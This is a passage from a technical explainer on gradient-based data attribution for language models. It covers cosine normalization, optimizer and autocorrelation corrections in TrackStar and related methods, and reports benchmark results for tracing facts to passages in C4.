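$$\frac{g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_m}{\|H^{-1}g_m\|},$$

which, for a given query, ranks documents by the cosine between the raw query gradient and the document's fully corrected gradient. It also puts A first, by 1.08 to 0.37. But like the one-sided score, it depends on the units of the parameters, whereas ℓ-relative influence does not, because a change of units leaves the losses the same.

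LESS is closer to the θ-relative variant because it also fixes the size of the parameter change, but for one Adam step instead of a retrained model. It ranks documents by the cosine between the query's gradient and Adam's update for each document, and so by how far the query's loss would fall if every update had the same norm.

The two variants gave similar results in Barshan and colleagues' experiments. Using a handwritten-digit classifier, they looked up the most helpful training example for each of 10,000 test images. Plain influence returned only 2,704 different examples, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.17. ℓ-relative influence returned 8,776 different examples, with an average probability of 0.94.

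For each of 100 test images, they then removed the top-ranked training example and retrained the model. The loss on the test image changed by an average of 0.0106 with plain influence and 0.0086 with ℓ-relative influence, a difference within the margin of error. The overall change in training losses was 0.88 with plain influence and 0.07 with ℓ-relative influence. The examples found with normalization therefore affected the test prediction about as much, but affected the model's other predictions far less.

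For example, a network that guesses the language of a surname classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. For this output, plain influence returned Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi". Relative influence returned "Gasyukov", "Haryukov" and other names ending in "kov".

These were all small models. Choe and colleagues had the same problem with outliers when they searched a billion tokens of web text for the sources of outputs from models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After they switched to ℓ-relative influence, the top result for a Llama answer about manipulating dreams was an article about deliberately inducing lucid dreams. Some of the other top results had no obvious connection to the output, especially with Pythia-1.4B. Choe and colleagues judged these results by reading them and did not measure how much the normalization helped.

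### Why normalization comes last

ℓ-relative influence divides by the norm of the corrected gradient, so a program has to apply the correction before it normalizes. Normalizing first can reverse a ranking. For example, with the same query and $V$, if document C has gradient $(20,1,0)$ and document D has gradient $(0,1,3)$, dividing by $\sqrt V$ changes C's gradient to $(2,1,0)$ and leaves D's unchanged.

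| Order of steps | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, then normalize | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Normalize the documents, then correct | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The second row divides the documents' scores by their raw norms of 20.0 and 3.2. C's raw norm comes almost entirely from the first parameter, where its gradient is only twice the usual size. Normalizing before the correction greatly lowers C's score because of this entry, which the correction then shrinks again. The corrected vectors also no longer have unit length, so the result is not a cosine.

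TrackStar therefore divides the gradient by $\sqrt V$, projects it, applies $R^{-1/2}$ and normalizes last. Changing $V$ or $R$ also changes the norms, so anyone who may want to adjust the correction later should store the unnormalized gradients.

### What normalization did for LESS

Xia and colleagues compared dot products with cosines by using each to select 5% of their fine-tuning examples. The table gives the resulting accuracy of Llama-2-7B, with the average length of the selected texts in brackets.

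| Selection | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 (105.4) | 52.7 (105.4) | 38.9 (105.4) |
| Dot product | 47.3 (11.3) | 52.3 (19.7) | 37.4 (19.0) |
| Cosine | 50.2 (15.1) | 56.2 (44.4) | 41.5 (101.2) |

Averaged over the three benchmarks, selecting data by cosine similarity scored 49.3, while dot products scored 45.7, slightly below the 46.0 of random selection. Normalization therefore gained 3.6 points, much more than the 0.8 points gained by replacing raw gradients with Adam's update in the paper's other comparison.

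The lengths of the selected texts support the explanation that dot products favor short texts because short texts have large gradients. For BBH, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, the texts selected by dot product were less than a fifth as long as the average, and the model trained on them was less accurate than one trained on randomly selected texts. Xia and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on short texts does not learn to write long answers. When cosines were used instead, the texts selected for BBH were almost as long as the average.

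For MMLU, however, the selected texts were still only a seventh as long as the average. This could be a remaining bias, or it could be a good match, because MMLU's answers are single letters. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from correcting for length. Normalization also removes differences in norm between texts of the same length, for example between an ordinary answer and a garbled one to which the model assigns very low probability. Comparing dot products and cosines on texts of equal length would separate the two effects.

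### What the cosine discards

A cosine doesn't measure how much a document changes the prediction. For example, a document E that the model already predicts almost perfectly might have a corrected gradient of only $(0.0005,0.001,0)$. This is parallel to the corrected query gradient, so E has a cosine of 1 and ranks above A. But E's dot product with the query is 0.00125, about 900 times smaller than A's 1.1, so E should rank near the bottom in a search for the documents with the largest effect.

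When a gradient is this small, rounding errors can determine its direction, and normalization scales them up. Random errors are unlikely to reach the top of a ranking, because in 65,536 dimensions the best of 365 million random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.02 with the query. Small gradients that point in a direction many texts share are a greater danger, since they can match a query's gradient even when their texts are unrelated to the query.

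The cosine also lowers the scores of documents that cover several subjects. Suppose one page consists of a single relevant sentence whose gradient is parallel to the query's, and another contains the same sentence plus 99 unrelated ones, whose gradients have the same norm and are at right angles to each other and to the query's. The second page's total gradient has ten times the norm, so its cosine is 0.1 instead of 1. If training adds up the token losses, though, both pages lower the query's loss by the same amount. A long encyclopedia article may well rank below a short page that merely repeats a fact the model learned from the article. Yu and colleagues address a similar dilution by averaging only a document's highest token scores.

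Normalizing also removes a useful property of TracIn's raw scores. They sum, to first order, to the drop in the query's loss over training, so one can add up the scores of a website's pages to find their share of the drop. A sum of cosines doesn't measure that share. This matters for paying data providers according to their contribution, which is the use that Choe and colleagues have in mind.

A document's gradient can have a small norm at the end of training because the model may have already learned its content, so the norm can understate the document's effect earlier in training. Dividing by the norm restores some of the score the document loses this way. If the model predicted every token with the same probability $p$, the loss gradient would be $1-p$ times the margin gradient, and normalizing would remove that factor, so both would give the same cosine. In real documents, $p$ varies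 between tokens, and normalizing the summed gradient does not change the low weight of tokens the model predicts confidently.

Chang and colleagues found some evidence that normalization loses little. The tail-patch score places no limit on how much a document changes the rest of the model, so in theory normalization could lower the score. In their tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, normalization raised it, and they conclude that normalization mainly removes noise. If the dot products had accurately predicted the size of the effects, the unnormalized ranking should have scored higher.

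The better choice also depends on the purpose of the search. Barshan and colleagues note that someone checking a dataset for spurious examples may want to see both rankings, because the outliers that make poor explanations are often the examples that need fixing. Storing the norm of each document's gradient would make both rankings available and add about 1.5 gigabytes to the 87-terabyte index of C4.

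There is also a middle way. Yu and colleagues write the dot product and the cosine as a single formula,

$$\frac{g_q\cdot g_m}{(\|g_q\|\,\|g_m\|)^{\rho}},$$

with $\rho=0$ for the dot product and $\rho=1$ for the cosine. They use only these two values, but one could also choose a value in between. With the two-sided gradients and $\rho=0.5$, A would already score higher than B, 1.02 to 0.63, and E would drop to 0.04.

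### Comparing scores between queries

Dividing a query's gradient by its norm scales all the scores for that query by the same factor, so their order does not change. This normalization matters when a method combines scores from several queries, because a query with a large gradient could otherwise outweigh the rest.

LESS solves only part of this problem because it averages the gradients of a subtask's examples before normalizing, so examples with larger gradients have more influence on the average. If two examples have gradients $(10,0)$ and $(0,1)$, their average is $(5,0.5)$. A training text whose gradient points in the same direction as the first example's has a cosine of 0.995 with this average, while one whose gradient points in the same direction as the second's has a cosine of 0.10. Normalizing the two gradients before averaging would give both texts a cosine of 0.71. In Xia and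 colleagues' experiments, this affects MMLU, which has five examples per subtask, and BBH, which has three, but not TydiQA, which has one example per language.

Even when every gradient has unit norm, some queries get higher cosines than others from nearly all training texts. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used LESS's scores to select data for seven benchmarks at once. On average, the training examples scored much higher for MMLU than for BBH, although they were more similar to BBH. LESS therefore chose many examples for their high MMLU scores, but this did not help even on MMLU. With 10% of the data selected, MMLU accuracy was 64.7, compared with 64.9 for a random selection, and the average over all seven benchmarks was 44.4, compared with 44.9.

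Length may again be part of the reason. Among six of the seven benchmarks, those with shorter answers tended to have higher average scores, with a correlation of −0.77. The seventh, a test of following instructions, did not fit the pattern, and the correlation across individual examples was only −0.08. Dai and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens may bias a gradient's direction as well as its norm.

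Noise is another possible cause, because it lowers cosines. In the example with shared parts and noise, a query that points exactly along the shared part has a typical cosine of 0.95 with the 1,000-token text but only 0.30 with the 10-token text. This favors long texts, the opposite of what Dai and colleagues saw, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that cosines can also depend on length when they compare a model's internal representations, averaged over tokens, rather than gradients. For English sentences and their German translations, differences in length accounted for a third of the variation in cosine.

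Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, derive a correction for noise when comparing whole datasets. If each gradient is a signal common to its dataset plus independent noise, the average cosine between datasets $A$ and $B$ is

$$\cos(\mu_A,\mu_B)\,\sqrt{c_A\,c_B},$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the signals and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines between different examples within each dataset. Two datasets with identical signals and $c$ values of 0.04 and 0.25 have an average cosine of 0.1. So do two datasets with $c=0.25$ each whose signals have a cosine of only 0.4. Dividing by $\sqrt{c_Ac_B}$ recovers the difference, and Kim and colleagues used the corrected values to show that gradients follow the format of an answer more than its task. The correction needs many examples per dataset, so it does not apply to a single document.

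Dai and colleagues use a simpler remedy. For each query, they subtract the average score over all training texts from each text's score and divide by the standard deviation. This doesn't change how the texts rank for a query, but a score of 3 now means three standard deviations above average for every query. In their tests with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, this step raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Choosing examples one at a time, each to help the task that the selection so far helps least, added up to 0.9 points more.

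## Removing directions that many examples share

Dividing by $\sqrt V$ corrects individual parameters whose gradients are usually large. It does little to remove a pattern that is weak in each parameter but spread over thousands of them, and a prompt template can produce such a pattern. Chang and colleagues wrote a template for each of 97 kinds of fact, all ending with a colon, as in "Carleton College is located in the following country:". A query's gradient comes only from the loss on the completion, but that loss depends on what the network computed while reading the prompt, so queries with the same template have similar gradients. A search can then return pages that resemble the template but have nothing to do with Carleton College.

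Suppose a template adds $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ to the gradient of each of 10,000 parameters, on top of independent noise with a variance of 1, and each parameter's sign is the same in every example. Each parameter's average squared gradient rises only from 1 to 1.01, so $\sqrt V$ hardly changes. Along the template's direction, however, the contributions add up to a length of $0.1\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=10$. The average squared gradient is therefore 101 in that direction and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. Detecting this difference requires a matrix that records how the gradients of different parameters vary together.

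### What $R^{-1/2}$ does

The gradient autocorrelation matrix $R$ is such a matrix. One can write it as $R=\sum_i s_i\,e_ie_i^{\top}$, where the $e_i$ are directions at right angles to one another and $s_i$ measures how large the squared gradients are along $e_i$. Then

$$R^{-1/2}g=\sum_i\frac{e_i\cdot g}{\sqrt{s_i}}\;e_i ,$$

so the correction divides the part of the gradient along each direction by the typical size of gradients in that direction. In the example, it divides the template's part by about 10 and leaves the rest unchanged. Statisticians call this whitening. It reduces a common direction to the same typical size as the others but does not delete it.

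TrackStar computes $R$ after dividing by $\sqrt V$ and applying the random projection. Even after projection to 65,536 numbers, a full $R$ would have 4.3 billion entries. Chang and colleagues therefore compute a separate $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix for each of the 16 groups of weights, for a total of 268 million entries. Because the computation needed to find $R^{-1/2}$ grows with the cube of the dimension, using the smaller matrices reduces it to about 1/256 of what the full matrix would require.

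The blocks ignore correlations between groups. If a template has a strength of 10 in each of the 16 groups, its total length is 40. With noise of variance 1, the full matrix would shrink this to about 1. The blocks shrink each group's part to about 1, leaving a total length of about 4. So a template that affects the whole network keeps more influence on the score than it would with the full matrix.

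Whitening also enlarges directions in which gradients are usually small, and these may contain mostly noise. One form of damping limits this by adding a constant $\varepsilon$ to every $s_i$. Choe and colleagues show that this damping multiplies each direction's contribution to the influence function by $s_i/(s_i+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=1$, a direction with $s_i=100$ keeps 99% of its contribution and one with $s_i=0.01$ keeps 1%.

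Shared directions can also be useful. In the digit-recognition experiment in *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left*, images of the right digit outscored others 71.9% of the time without $R$ and 64.1% of the time when $R$ was applied to the projected gradients. The paper attributes the drop to whitening suppressing the broad features that images of the same digit share. The experiment was a small illustration with 144 projected dimensions, but it shows that whitening helps only if the shared directions are less relevant than the rest.

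### Mixing in the queries

An $R$ computed from training documents does not solve the template problem, because the template is common among the queries but rare in web text. Chang and colleagues found that their searches still returned pages that mostly resembled the template. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (*Concept Influence*, 2026) also warn that attribution from single test examples can favor training examples with similar syntax over those with similar meaning.

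TrackStar therefore mixes two matrices, $R_{\text{train}}$ from the documents and $R_{\text{eval}}$ from the queries:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}} .$$

Suppose a space has two directions, the first for the template and the second for the fact, and the query's gradient is $(10,1)$. If $R_{\text{train}}=\text{diag}(1,1)$ and $R_{\text{eval}}=\text{diag}(100,1)$, mixing them with weight $\lambda=0.9$ on $R_{\text{eval}}$ gives $R=\text{diag}(90.1,\,1)$. Multiplying the gradient by $R^{-1/2}$ then divides its template component by about 9.5 and leaves its fact component unchanged.

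| Document | Cosine with $R_{\text{train}}$ only | Cosine with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Template only, $(5,0)$ | 0.995 | 0.725 |
| Contains the fact, $(1,1)$ | 0.774 | 0.761 |

The document with the fact now ranks first, but its lead is small because the corrected query, $(1.05,1)$, still gives the template about as much weight as the fact.

Multiplying only the query by $R^{-1}$, then taking the cosine with the uncorrected documents, would suppress the template more strongly. The template-only document would drop to 0.110, and the one with the fact would score 0.781. But a third document, $(5,1)$, which states the fact in wording close to the template, would score only 0.303, because its large template component still adds to the vector's length. When both the query and the documents are multiplied by $R^{-1/2}$, this document scores 0.947, the highest of the three.

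According to Bergson's documentation, correcting the query with $R^{-1}$ is enough for a dot product, but a cosine requires applying $R^{-1/2}$ to both the query and the stored vectors. With a cosine, each new $R_{\text{eval}}$ therefore requires another pass over the stored vectors.

### Why the queries' matrix fails on its own

If $R_{\text{eval}}$ replaced $R_{\text{train}}$ completely, whitening would greatly enlarge components along directions that are rare among the queries. For example, suppose a third direction, for ordinary content, has an entry of 1 in $R_{\text{train}}$ and 0.0001 in $R_{\text{eval}}$. The query is now $(10,1,0.01)$, with only a small component in that direction.

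| Document | $R_{\text{eval}}$ only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Fact and ordinary content, $(1,1,1)$ | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| Template and ordinary content, $(5,0,1)$ | 0.580 | 0.141 |
| Ordinary content only, $(0,0,1)$ | 0.577 | 0.022 |

With $R_{\text{eval}}$ alone, the correction multiplies the third direction by 100. That direction then dominates every document's vector, and the three documents become almost indistinguishable. The mixture's entry for that direction is about 0.1, so the correction multiplies it by only about 3.

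With few queries, $R_{\text{eval}}$ may not have an inverse. For example, 400 queries can cover at most 400 of the 4,096 dimensions in a block, and $R_{\text{eval}}$ is zero in the rest. Adding $(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$ solves this as damping would, but it adds more in the directions where the documents' gradients are large.

### Setting $\lambda$

Chang and colleagues wanted to downweight roughly the 1,000 strongest of the queries' 65,536 components, or 1.5%. They sorted the singular values of each matrix, which here are the numbers $s_i$, and chose $\lambda$ so that the 1,000th largest values of $\lambda R_{\text{eval}}$ and $(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$ were about equal. Writing $s_{\text{eval}}$ and $s_{\text{train}}$ for the 1,000th values before weighting, this gives

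$$\lambda=\frac{s_{\text{train}}}{s_{\text{train}}+s_{\text{eval}}} .$$

Above the crossing point the queries' values are larger and mostly determine the correction. Below it, the documents' values do.

The result was $\lambda=0.90$ for the Wikipedia sentences of T-REx, the dataset that supplied the facts, and $\lambda=0.99$ for C4. By the formula, $s_{\text{train}}$ is about 9 times as large as $s_{\text{eval}}$ for T-REx and 99 times as large for C4. C4 passages are longer than single sentences, so their summed gradients and the entries of $R_{\text{train}}$ are larger, and $R_{\text{eval}}$ needs more weight to have the same effect. The higher $\lambda$ does not mean that the queries matter more on C4. Because of this difference in scale, a $\lambda$ copied from another corpus could downweight far too many components or almost none.

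The rule is approximate because it compares two sorted lists of sizes, and the 1,000th direction in one list is generally not the 1,000th in the other. Chang and colleagues tried values from 0.50 to 0.999 and found that 0.90 and 0.99 worked well, but they leave open how many components are best for a given task.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

The mixture adapts the method to the queries used to test it. $R_{\text{eval}}$ contains no information about which documents state a fact, so it cannot reveal the correct rankings, but it makes each query's results depend on the other queries in the set. The same question about Carleton College can return different pages when the other queries are arithmetic problems, and someone with a single question has no set to compute $R_{\text{eval}}$ from.

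Removing shared directions also requires deciding what is irrelevant. Pages that teach the model to answer with a country name, such as a directory of other colleges, do influence the prediction, and downweighting the template hides some of that influence. If most of the queries had the same answer, the mixture would downweight the answer too. Chang and colleagues limited how many of their queries shared a relation and an answer, which should have reduced this risk.

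The theory behind the influence function does not cover this step either. $R_{\text{train}}$ approximates the curvature of the training loss, and $R_{\text{eval}}$ is not part of that curvature because the model was not trained on the queries. The mixture makes more sense as an extension of relative influence, because it limits how much a document may change the model's predictions on a blend of training texts and queries. A document that would affect all the queries at once therefore gets a lower score.

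Chang and colleagues agree that the choice is somewhat subjective. They reply that any set of examples can define what should count less, so $R_{\text{eval}}$ does not have to come from the evaluation queries. When no task is known in advance, the ordinary $R_{\text{train}}$ can be used instead, though it performs slightly worse. They used $R_{\text{train}}$ for commonsense questions, arithmetic and story generation, because the number of components to downweight depends on the task.

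An experiment in Bergson's *Experiment Walkthroughs* shows how other examples could define the unwanted direction. Its training set states each fact in only one style, 95% in the style of Shakespeare and 5% in pirate speech. Each query states its fact in the other style, so any top result in the query's own style is about the wrong fact. One correction takes the difference $d$ between the two styles' average training gradients and builds the matrix $dd^{\top}+\varepsilon I$. If $d$ has length 10 and $\varepsilon=1$, the inverse of this matrix shrinks the style direction by a factor of 101 and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. This correction requires texts with known styles but no queries.

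The best results in that experiment came when the program rewrote each query as a plain question with an answer, such as "Where does Paul Tilmouth work? Siemens", used only the gradient of the answer and applied the training set's $R$. The documentation reports a significant margin over the other methods but gives no figures. Chang and colleagues also use only the answer's gradient but still found template matches, so using only that gradient does not always make the mixture unnecessary.

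### The complete TrackStar score

With the mixture in place, TrackStar computes

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V},\qquad \text{score}(m,q)=\frac{G(m)\cdot G(q)}{\|G(m)\|\,\|G(q)\|}$$

in the following order:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every training passage, summed over all its tokens, and for every query, summed over the tokens of the completion. Leave out the token embedding layer.
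2. Divide each entry by that parameter's $\sqrt V$.
3. Project each of the 16 groups of weights to $64\times64=4{,}096$ numbers, using the same random matrices for passages and queries.
4. For each group, compute $R_{\text{train}}$ from the passages and $R_{\text{eval}}$ from the queries. Choose $\lambda$ and mix them.
5. Multiply each group's 4,096 numbers by that group's $R^{-1/2}$.
6. Join the 16 groups into one vector of 65,536 numbers and divide it by its length.
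7. Take the dot product of the query's vector with every passage's vector, and rank the passages from highest to lowest.

Step 6 normalizes the vector as a whole, so groups in which a passage has larger corrected gradients still count more. Chang and colleagues score every passage in step 7 without first narrowing the candidates by keyword search.

### TrackStar in Bergson

According to Bergson's *Trackstar* page, a single command runs most of this procedure. It computes one set of matrices from the training data and another from the queries, mixes them, builds an index of the query gradients and scores the training data against it. Because the command stores the queries' gradients instead of the training documents', it needs little disk space, but it must compute the documents' gradients again for each new set of queries. Users who expect many queries can build a reusable index of the documents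 with the library's other commands.

By default, Bergson projects each weight matrix separately to $16\times16=256$ numbers and computes a separate $R$ for each one, whereas Chang and colleagues pool the weights of four layers. Bergson chooses $\lambda$ automatically, with a default target of 1,000 downweighted components. For a model with 24 weight matrices, the projected gradient has 6,144 numbers, so 1,000 components are 16% of the total, compared with 1.5% in Chang and colleagues' setup. A lower target is probably better with the small projection.

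The optimizer's $V$ is a separate option that the example command on the *Trackstar* page does not set, so a user who copies the command may skip step 2.

Averaging queries can also conflict with the mixture, because averaging preserves what the queries have in common while $R_{\text{eval}}$ downweights it. Quirke and colleagues give a sample configuration that searches a training set for documents related to a benchmark of multiple-choice biosecurity questions, with the questions' gradients averaged into one query. Downweighting the multiple-choice format is useful, but the questions also share their subject, which the search is meant to find. Computing $R_{\text{eval}}$ from multiple-choice questions on other subjects would downweight the format while leaving most of the biosecurity content intact.

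## Fact tracing across a pretraining corpus

Early tests of fact tracing ranked short lists of candidates instead of a whole corpus. In Akyürek and colleagues' FTRACE benchmark, each list contained the true proponents, the top 100 BM25 results, 100 examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 random examples.

On facts that the model learned in fine-tuning, BM25 reached an MRR of 0.78. TracIn reached 0.49 with gradients from the fine-tuned model and 0.62 with gradients from before fine-tuning, when the model had not yet trained on these examples (though its pretraining data included Wikipedia). So a method can rank the right sentences highly without detecting whether the model learned from them.

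### Three models and two collections of text

Chang and colleagues searched the whole pretraining corpus without first narrowing it to a shortlist. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each for two passes over C4. The facts came from T-REx, a dataset of triples, such as (Carleton College, country, USA), extracted from Wikipedia by software. Of 1.2 million facts, the models completed 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% correctly, from smallest to largest.

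The 5,415 test queries are not a random sample of these facts. Chang and colleagues counted the C4 passages that mention both names in a fact and sorted the facts into six ranges, from at most ten passages up to a million. They drew 1,000 facts from each range except the highest, which supplied only 415. They also limited the number of facts that all three models got wrong. The largest model answers about 71% of the queries correctly, so the test mostly covers facts that this model already knows.

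The first of the two searches covers 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. On average, 2.5 of them state a given fact. The T-REx labels make this search easy to grade. But these sentences are not the models' training data, although some probably appear on pages in C4. A good tail-patch score here therefore means that training on a sentence would help the model, but it doesn't show that the sentence helped during pretraining.

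The second search uses the 87-terabyte index and covers all 365 million passages of C4, the models' entire training corpus. C4 has no labels, so an 11-billion-parameter language model checked whether any three consecutive sentences of a passage support the fact. In hand checks, this model had a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%.

### What each correction adds

The table shows the results of the T-REx search for the 8-billion-parameter model. Tail-patch scores are in percentage points.

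| Ranking method | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 | +0.35% |
| Unit length | 0.266 | 0.358 | +0.65% |
| Unit length and $V$ | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71% |
| Unit length and $R$ | 0.290 | 0.399 | +0.85% |
| Unit length, $V$ and $R$ | 0.295 | 0.406 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar (the same with mixed $R$) | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% |
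| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% |
| Annotated true sentences | | | +0.52% |

Gecko is a Google model that turns texts into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. All the gradient rows use the loss as the output function. Chang and colleagues match several of these rows to earlier methods. The plain dot product is TracIn at a single checkpoint, and the row with $R$ is the method of Choe and colleagues. The row with $V$ corresponds to the work of Akyürek and colleagues and, more loosely, to LESS, which divides only the document's gradient by $\sqrt V$.

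Normalization makes by far the largest difference. It raises MRR by 0.202, two-thirds of the total gain from the plain dot product to TrackStar, and accounts for more than half of the rise in the tail-patch score. It helps this much even though these candidates are single sentences, which vary much less in length than web pages.

Chang and colleagues attribute the higher tail-patch score to reduced noise. Another possible explanation is Adafactor, which, as Shazeer and Stern designed it, caps the overall size of the update to each weight matrix. A single passage usually has a much larger gradient than the average over a batch of 1,024, so most tail-patch steps would reach this cap and move the parameters about equally far. If the cap was in place, the tail patch removes most of the differences in gradient length, and a cosine should predict its result better than a dot product.

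$V$ and $R$ largely substitute for each other for finding sentences that state the fact. With normalization, $V$ adds 0.034 to MRR and $R$ adds 0.024, but the two together add only 0.029. One would expect this overlap because both approximate the same curvature.

For the tail-patch score, $R$ makes $V$ nearly redundant, but not the reverse. Adding $V$ raises the score by 0.06 points without $R$ and 0.02 with it, while adding $R$ raises it by 0.20 points without $V$ and 0.16 with it. $V$ presumably can't replace $R$ because it contains no information about how the gradients of different parameters vary together. Someone who has a model's weights but not its optimizer state would therefore lose little on this test by using $R$ alone.

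Mixing the queries' gradients into $R$ adds 0.070 to MRR but only 0.03 points to the tail-patch score. So the template-like texts that the mixture ranks lower apparently raise the target's probability almost as much as the texts that replace them.

### The search through C4

Computing gradients for all of C4 is expensive, so Chang and colleagues ran fewer variants there.

| Ranking method | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch score |
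|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ without unit length | 0.003 | 0.015 | +0.04% |
| $V$ with unit length | 0.252 | 0.393 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |

Without normalization, the method fails almost completely, even with the optimizer correction. The passages it retrieves hardly change the prediction. The plain dot product was still somewhat useful on T-REx, and the difference is probably due to the length of C4 passages.

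TrackStar's other additions, $R$ and the mixture, raise MRR by 0.086 and the tail-patch score by 0.16 points. On T-REx, the same additions raised them by 0.065 and 0.19, so both scores improve on two very different collections. For 51.5% of the queries, TrackStar places a passage that supports the fact among its top ten out of 365 million.

The table has no row for normalized gradients without $V$, so the only large-scale evidence for the optimizer correction itself comes from T-REx, where it was the least important of the changes.

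Every method in the table except the dot product without normalization has a higher tail-patch score on C4 than on T-REx. BM25's score doubles from +0.41% to +0.83%. A larger collection gives each method better candidates, and a long passage can repeat the relevant words many times. TrackStar's top passages raise the target's probability 2.5 times as much as BM25's do on C4, compared with 2.2 times on T-REx.

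### Why text search finds more statements of the fact

BM25 can find sentences that say where Carleton College is mostly by matching the name, because almost all of them contain "Carleton College" and few other sentences do. The gradient for the completion "USA", however, depends on everything that makes the model output "USA", including the form of the question, how common the answer is in general, and the name's resemblance to other college names. Only part of the gradient is specific to Carleton, and compressing the gradient to 65,536 numbers may lose that part.

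The T-REx labels also slightly favor word matching, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Within an abstract known to state a fact, they counted any sentence containing the names of both entities as stating it. They did this after finding that the original annotations missed many such sentences.

BM25 does worse when an entity has several names. Akyürek and colleagues built a second dataset from invented facts and gave each entity multiple names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On shortlists from this dataset, TracIn reached an MRR of 1.00 and BM25 0.88.

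*DATE-LM* also tests whether methods can trace false facts to the altered training examples behind them. In half of the training examples for a set of entities, it replaces the right answer with the same wrong one, such as "Canada" instead of "Italy". A model trained on these examples then outputs that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, although the altered examples may concern a cheese or some other subject. With Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity of raw gradients reached an MRR of 0.970, compared with 0.826 for BM25.

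Removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and retraining lowered the rate of false answers to 1% when examples were ranked by gradient cosine and to 27% when they were ranked by BM25. The gap was narrower for the two smaller models, with 10% versus 22% for Llama-3.2-1B and 13% versus 18% for Pythia-1B. The documents responsible for an answer here do not state the queried fact, so searching for statements of that fact targets the wrong documents.

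### Why true sentences have a small effect

A training step on a sentence that T-REx labels as stating the fact raises the target's probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's selections. Whether the 8-billion-parameter model already answers a query correctly explains part of this difference.

| Documents used for the step | Model already right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
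| Annotated true sentences | +0.32% | +1.10% |
| BM25 | +0.30% | +0.66% |
| Gecko | +0.21% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | +0.69% | +1.42% |

For facts the model already gets right, a true sentence has less than half the effect of a TrackStar selection, compared with more than three-quarters for facts it gets wrong. Much of the gap on the full set therefore comes from facts the model has learned, for which one more statement adds little information. Chang and colleagues give this explanation, known as saturation, for the generally lower scores on facts the model gets right.

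TrackStar's documents still do better on the same facts, which saturation doesn't explain. Sentence form may be part of the reason. A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so a sentence that puts "United States" before "Carleton College" does little to teach it to predict the country from the college. The tail patch also measures the probability of one particular wording, so a sentence ending in "Minnesota, United States" may raise the probability of "USA" less than a list of unrelated addresses that all end in "USA". TrackStar can select for such details because it compares gradients, while the labels only indicate whether the fact is present.

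Some labels are also wrong because T-REx was compiled automatically. The set of true sentences is small and not ranked by effectiveness. With only the top document for each query, TrackStar's score rises to +1.90% and the true sentences' score rises to +0.89%.

### Influential passages that do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten C4 passages by what they contain. For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the results support the fact, and another 40% match at least part of one of the names. Over all queries, 62% of the results contain at least part of the answer. Such passages might raise the probability of the answer regardless of the question.

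Names account for many of the partial matches. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answers "Addis Ababa". The top passage is a biography of a different man, Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The second is a comment on a song called "Addis Ababa Bete" by the singer Alemayehu Eshete. Neither mentions Shumye. The model may have guessed from the first name that he was Ethiopian and then chosen the capital. Partial matches like these are more common for rare facts.

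Other passages supply one step in inferring the fact. For example, the model outputs "Dutch" when asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema. The top passage mentions that he was born in Amsterdam and that his ancestors came from the Netherlands, but not what language he spoke. The judge did not count it as stating the fact, although most readers would accept it as good evidence. TrackStar's MRR is therefore low partly because the definition of a correct result is strict.

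Some of TrackStar's top results are errors. For example, its top result for the city where Cadillac was founded is an announcement for a podcast about comics. Chang and colleagues found relatively few entirely irrelevant results, and many of those were long or repetitive. The average tail-patch score does not separate useful guesses from noise, so a passage that TrackStar ranks first may not have influenced the model.

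The share of supporting passages falls again for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 passages. Some of these queries make no sense, such as one about which country "City" is in. For others, the model probably learned the fact so early that its gradients at the end of training contain little trace of it.

The same analysis can help explain a model's mistakes. Chang and colleagues searched for the sources of the largest model's answers to the 1,592 queries it got wrong. In 28.5% of cases they found a passage that supports the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the model calls Ricky Gervais an actor where the T-REx answer is "comedian", and he is both. Most of the other passages match only part of a name, as one would expect if the model was guessing.

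### Model size, training and projection dimension

As the model gets larger and training goes on, TrackStar finds more passages that state the fact being traced. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that better models rely more on texts that imply a fact and less on loose associations. If they are right, attribution would be easier to use on newer models.

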